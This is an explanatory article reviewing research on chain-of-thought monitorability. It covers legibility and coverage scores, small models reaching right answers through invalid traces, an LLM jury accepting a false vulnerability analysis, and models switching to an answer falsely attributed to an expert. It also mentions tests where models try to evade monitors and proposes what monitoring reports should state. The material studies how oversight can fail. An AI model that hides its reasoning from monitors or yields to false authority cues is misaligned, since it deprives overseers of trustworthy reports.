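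In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score traces on two other features. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. An AI rater gave several leading models high marks for both.

A monitor could do little with a trace that was unreadable or left out most of the reasoning, so it makes sense to measure readability and completeness. But a clear and complete argument that the metal spoon is colder would also score well. Neither measure tests whether traces differ between good and bad behaviour. Emmons and colleagues present the two measures as a complement to tests with models that try to evade the monitor.

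### Right answers with invalid traces

A monitor could also check whether each step is valid. This is hard to do automatically for ordinary text, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems for which a program can determine exactly what each step should use.

In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. To find the number of organs per manatee, the model should add the glands to the ilea. If it added the number of manatees instead of the glands, its arithmetic would be correct and the total would be the same, but the program would reject the step for using the wrong quantity.

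The researchers trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They then tested one of them on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Of the 750 invalid traces in the last row, 384 contained no error of form or arithmetic. A monitor could detect those 384 only by comparing each one with the problem.

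Luck explains part of the result. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, and a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. At the hardest level, the model gave a wrong answer, an invalid trace, or both on 2,470 problems. It still answered 750 of those (30%) correctly, about twice the program's rate.

Validity is still of some use as a sign of correctness. At the study's hardest level, 68.4% of right answers came with valid traces, and a trace that passes all the checks should usually end in the right answer. But it would be a mistake to assume that a trace is valid because the answer is right, or that traces are as reliable on hard problems as on familiar ones.

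A trace can also help a model answer correctly without helping its reader. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces with roughly the first tenth of the sentences scrambled. That model answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, versus 58.0% for the model trained on intact traces, although none of its own traces passed the checks.

These models had only 124 million parameters and did only this kind of arithmetic, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The study also did not measure faithfulness or test a safety monitor.

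### Faithful traces and successful monitors

Making traces more faithful may not solve the monitor's problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use two case studies to argue that faithfulness does not establish monitorability, nor monitorability faithfulness.

In the first, models looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a direction in the activations of one model, DeepSeek-14B, that corresponded to identifying a vulnerability. Removing activity along this direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This suggests that the reasoning step in the trace had some connection to what the model was doing internally.

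Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect, given the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict on DeepSeek-14B's analyses matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, the majority verdict labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

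The jury unanimously accepted one of those analyses, in which null characters in a piece of text supposedly made the program reserve too little memory, causing an overflow. The copy actually fits, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. When the researchers used a stricter rubric that required quotations from the code, the jury called almost nothing correct. This looks more like a change in the jury's threshold for accepting an analysis (c) than an improvement in its ability to tell correct analyses from incorrect ones (d′). An independent expert with the same materials agreed much better with the human labels.

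This shows that a monitor can fail even when it has all the information it needs. It is weaker evidence that a monitor can fail on a *faithful* trace, because the difference between the chosen direction and the random ones was small (p = 0.051 for changed verdicts). Li, Ma and colleagues do not treat this result as full proof of faithfulness.

The second case study used factual questions with a false hint that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. One question asked what a passage by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem illustrated. DeepSeek-14B correctly chose pilgrimages but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the prompt attributed that answer to a Stanford professor.

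A GPT-5.4 monitor, which also had the correct answers, correctly classified all 22 cases, 11 in which the model had switched and 11 in which it hadn't. But every switched case ended in the hinted answer and every other case in the correct one, so a rule based only on the final answer also got all 22 right. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the trace helped. The monitor's score is also imprecise, because 11 switched cases are too few to rule out that it would miss about a quarter of such cases.

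The researchers also could not tell from the monitor's success how the hint had worked. They tried seven ways to find a specific place in the model responsible for its effect, and none succeeded. The trace mentioned the expert in 73% of the cases they selected for this work, but they could not establish whether the mention matched the hint's actual role.

Engineers who confuse the two properties may try to improve the wrong one. If a developer responded to the security jury's failure by training models to write longer, more explicit traces, the jury might still accept the false claim about null characters.

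### What a monitoring report should state

Li, Ma and colleagues propose attaching a short statement to every claim about monitoring. The statement lists the property claimed, the text or internal data examined, and each link in the argument from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict. It also records whether the evidence supports each link, fails to support it, or leaves it as an assumption. Based on the study of expert hints, they would let a university use the monitor to flag answers swayed by false authority in similar cases, but would not let the university show students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

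Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models, and to consider these results when deciding whether to train or release a model. In the table, "tested" means researchers have made the comparison and it revealed something a simpler report would not have shown. "Inferred" means the recommendation follows from other evidence.

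| What to report | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| The same monitor's results on the same cases, with and without the trace | Tested with a small monitor and a stronger one |
| The score of a simple rule, such as reading only the final answer or always giving the same verdict | Tested in both of Li, Ma and colleagues' case studies |
| Separate results for harmful and harmless cases | Tested with judges of answers; inferred for monitors of behaviour |
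| d′ and c, with the formula and the number of cases | Inferred from the same work on judges of answers |
| Results on tasks harder than the familiar ones | Tested for trace validity in small models; inferred for monitors of current models |
| Results when the model is trying to avoid detection | Tested by OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
| Evidence of faithfulness, kept apart from the monitor's score | Inferred from the two case studies, which are small |
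| Whether the monitor read the raw trace, a summary or an explanation written for users | Inferred, since a summary may leave out doubts and corrections |
| How many detections relied on a disclosed fact, such as a plan or a hint followed | Inferred from the difference between revealing a fact and arguing for an output |
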